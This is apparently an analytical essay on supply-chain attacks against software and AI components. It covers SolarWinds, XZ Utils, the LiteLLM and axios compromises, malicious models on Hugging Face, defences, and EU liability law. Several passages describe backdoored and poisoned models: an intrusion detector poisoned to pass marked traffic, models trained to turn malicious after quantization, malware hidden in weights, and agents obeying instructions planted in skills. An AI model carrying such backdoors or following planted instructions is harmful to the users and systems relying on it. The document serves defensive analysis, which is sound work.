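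In 2020, the attackers behind the SolarWinds breach hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program for monitoring company networks. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, but American officials found that the attackers went on to break into only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the total. Ignoring the rest would be a waste for a thief who sells in bulk, but spies had good reason to do so, since each extra intrusion increased the risk of discovery.

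The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in most Linux systems, took even more patience. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021, gained its maintainer's trust and, in early 2024, added a backdoor that would have let the holder of one private key run commands on many Linux servers. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, so more than two years of work produced almost no installations. Many researchers suspect a state because few criminals would work on one attack for so long, but nobody has established who Jia Tan was.

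Investigators attribute the axios attack of March 2026 to North Korea, but the group they blame needs many machines and quick returns, as a criminal gang does, because it raises money for the state by stealing cryptocurrency. Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week, or about 10,000 times a minute, which is over four times LiteLLM's rate. The attacker's aim therefore predicts the method better than government involvement does.

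SolarWinds and XZ were both code backdoors. A spy service that wants to get into an ordinary computer has little reason to train a model to do it. A trained backdoor would be more attractive when the attacker wants to control the model's output. Reese and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects intruders, which an attacker could poison so that traffic with a hidden marker always passes. A trained backdoor might also help against a network with no internet connection, where malware could not send stolen keys out but a trigger could still come in with the data the model reads.

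### Seven claimed differences

Ordinary packages on npm and PyPI offer attackers, at least in part, most of the advantages that writers on AI security often cite as reasons to target AI components instead.

| Claimed difference | Do npm and PyPI share it? | Term of the model it would raise |
|---|---|---|
| Files nobody can read | Partly | Installations, because discovery takes longer |
| Execution on load | Yes | Share that execute |
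| Hurried adoption of new releases | Yes, though the degree may differ | Installations |
| Unofficial conversions | Rarely | Installations |
| Concentrated keys | Yes, in some tools | Value per foothold |
| Dependence on one hub | Yes | Installations |
| Agents that install by themselves | Partly | Installations and share that execute |

Conventional attackers also use files that nobody reads. The XZ backdoor was hidden in binary files that looked like test data, and SolarWinds shipped Orion as a compiled program. Even readable malicious code can pass an inspection. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes how LiteLLM 1.107.0 stole credentials. The same entry includes a verdict from Amazon's automated inspector, added eight days after the attack, that the release contained no code for harvesting credentials. But analysts can take a compiled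 program apart, which they can't do with a model's weights. This difference has mattered little so far because the known attacks on real users did not alter the weights.

Execution on load is, if anything, a greater problem for packages than for models. An npm package can run a script during installation, as the Mastra malware did, and Python's startup files can run code that no program has called. Pickle files are just as dangerous, but model publishers have largely moved to safetensors. For GGUF files, the only publicly known case of execution on load is the old llama-cpp-python flaw that JFrog documented.

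It is harder to judge whether AI developers adopt new releases faster than other developers. They have reasons to, since a new model may be cheaper or better than last month's, and a library like LiteLLM needs an update before it can use some new models. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version, but without the same figure for popular packages in other fields, it is unclear whether that is high. Python and JavaScript developers in general have also long left dependencies unpinned.

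Unofficial conversions are the clearest difference. Someone who wants axios normally gets it from its developers, but someone who wants a model for a laptop often gets a stranger's compressed copy. Fogel counted over 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF, and notes that third parties redistribute many of them. Linux distributions also repackage other people's software, but usually through a known group of maintainers with shared rules, whereas anyone with an account can upload a converted model to a hub.

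A volunteer who compresses a model and republishes it can also spread an attack unknowingly. Compression rounds the model's weights, and researchers have trained models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after rounding. In one test, rounding raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. Someone who tested only the original model would find nothing wrong.

LiteLLM's collection of keys made it unusually valuable, but other tools hold many keys too. ITPro quotes Kiran Raj, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, who puts LiteLLM in the same class as Trivy and the Checkmarx scanner because all three run close to valuable credentials. Orion similarly had wide access to its customers' networks. AI adds a new kind of key that is easy to resell, because access to a paid model is useful to almost any buyer.

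Most open-weight models come from Hugging Face, but npm and PyPI are just as dominant for JavaScript and Python packages. A single hub gives an attacker a large audience, but it also lets defenders scan every component and remove a malicious one in one place. Having several hubs can prolong an attack. When Hugging Face removed the timdedid models, the copy on Ollama stayed online.

Build pipelines installed software without human approval long before AI agents did. CloudSEK gives this automatic installation as the reason the March malware could spread so quickly. But a pipeline downloads what a developer has listed, while an agent may choose a component itself by reading descriptions that an attacker wrote, invent a package name, or obey instructions in a skill. This automatic choice is new. The largest attacks of 2026 didn't depend on it, but it should become more important as people let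 agents work for longer without supervision.

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

The main reason for scepticism is that few real attacks have come through models. Düzgün's scan found about one malicious repository in every 650,000, and Splunk had found no malicious templates in January. An engineer who downloads a well-known model from its original publisher is very unlikely to get a malicious one.

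The case is stronger when measured by downloads instead of repositories. Repositories that offered models in both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion downloads a month in March 2025, while the five malicious models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November 2026. The dates differ, but on these numbers the five account for fewer than two downloads in a million. In March 2026, about one in 800 of a month's LiteLLM downloads was malicious. An AI developer in 2026 faced more risk from a routine package update than from a model file.

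Many of the strongest warnings come from companies that sell security products. InfoStealers calls the LiteLLM data the "largest AI supply chain breach of 2026" and directs readers to Hudson Rock's commercial platform, where customers can access the data. CloudSEK's press release offers an exposure checker. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed with several affected organisations that the data is genuine, but according to Help Net Security, he blamed poor security practices around AI, not the technology itself. The attackers began with a badly configured workflow in a conventional security scanner.

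A finding can be true even when its publisher has a commercial interest in it, and some companies have an interest in reporting low figures. LiteLLM gives the lowest estimate of how long the March malware was online, at 40 minutes.

Only 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories contained the GGUF files that Düzgün examined, and the rate among those is about one in 45,000. The scan did not cover pickle files, trained backdoors or the Python code that comes with some models. Malware can also be hidden in the weights themselves. Düzgün cites a 2021 study, EvilModel, which stored it in the least significant digits, where changes hardly affect the model's answers.

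Most importantly, the scan counted only models that were online on a single day. Hugging Face had already removed the fake Privacy Filter (in May), the nullifAI models and the fake Qwen2, so the count couldn't include them. Finding five malicious models on one day would suggest roughly 900 in a year if they stayed online for two days on average, but about 30 if they stayed for two months. Nobody has published the average, so we can't work out from the scan how many attacks occur in a year.

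A low rate of backdoors among repositories is also a poor measure of the threat from targeted attacks. The backdoor discovered in XZ Utils in March 2024 was in one project among millions, but it could have given the attacker access to a large share of the world's servers.

### How each defence changes the attacker's profit

| Defence | Term of the model it changes |
|---|---|
| Lock files, pinning, cooldowns and faster removal by registries | Reduces installations while exposed |
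| Safetensors, restricted loaders, blocked installation scripts and limits on what agents may run | Reduces the share that execute |
| Separate keys with few permissions, spending limits and quick cancellation | Reduces the value per foothold |
| Short-lived publishing credentials, a second person's approval and signatures tied to a known publisher | Raises the cost of the attack |
| Investigation, arrests and the seizure of stolen money | Raises the expected penalty |

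The defences in the first three rows reduce the profit from a large attack more than raising its cost does. If an attack has 60,000 executions worth $10 each and costs $50,000, the profit before any penalty is $550,000. Doubling the cost reduces it to $500,000, while halving the number of executions reduces it to $250,000. For a small attack like Mir2k, even an extra hour of work for each account could make it unprofitable.

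The October attack on LiteLLM is some evidence for both effects. The stronger release process meant the attacker needed several engineers' tokens instead of one publishing token, and the attack happened anyway. But it reached fewer people. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. LiteLLM would normally have had about 237,000 downloads in the 104 minutes the malware was on PyPI, based on the rate of 23 million a week that Help Net Security reports from Socket. Roughly a fifth of installs therefore took the malicious version, compared with more than a third in March by the same method. More users may have pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, or set their installers to wait before taking new releases. GitHub and other platforms also introduced short delays for new releases in response to TeamPCP's attacks, according to Computer Crime Research Center. With only two attacks to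 compare, the difference could also be chance.

Unlike most defences, cancelling keys quickly still works after the theft. If a company replaces every exposed key within an hour, a thief who needs four hours to test them has no working keys to sell. Many victims of the March attack could not do this because they didn't know they had installed LiteLLM.

Arrests have little effect on attackers whose own government protects them. The expected penalty for a North Korean state group is close to zero, so defenders have to reduce the attacker's expected return in other ways.

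### Who pays for the damage

The victim usually bears the loss. Open-source licences give users little claim against the developer. The MIT licence, which covers most of LiteLLM's code, offers the software "as is" and disclaims liability. Contracts for cloud services generally make customers responsible for what happens under their accounts, so a company whose keys are stolen may have to pay for a stranger's use of a model. Providers sometimes waive these charges but do not always have to.

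When personal data leaks, the people affected usually seek compensation from the company that held it, as the contractors who sued Mercor did. European Union data protection law lets them claim compensation unless the company proves that it was not in any way responsible. The company may then try to recover the money from a supplier, but a free package normally comes without a contract that would allow this.

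Commercial software vendors have not faced much liability either. SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, and in November 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against the company. Both cases concerned what SolarWinds had told investors about its security, so neither compensated the customers whose networks the attackers had entered.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts more duties on software sellers. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on an incident is due a month after that notification. Most of the Act's other duties, including checking third-party components such as open-source ones, apply from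 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An attack that puts malicious code into a product can count as a severe incident, so the reporting duty could cover a release like LiteLLM 1.107.0, which appeared about six weeks after the duty began, but not the March release, which came before it. Whether the Act applies to a project depends on how its developer makes money. The Act exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so an anonymous volunteer who converts models for free probably has no duties. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects have lighter duties, without fines. The Act's introductory text also states that merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market, so Hugging Face and PyPI do not become responsible for every upload. The Act was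 written for programs, and it is less clear how it treats a file of weights published without any software.

The Act requires suppliers to report attacks and take precautions, but it does not itself give victims a right to compensation. A separate EU directive on product liability does, for software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including software with inadequate security, even if they were not negligent. A manufacturer who builds a free component into a commercial product can also be liable for that component's defects. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files, so a company that has to replace thousands of keys after installing a poisoned package cannot claim under the directive.
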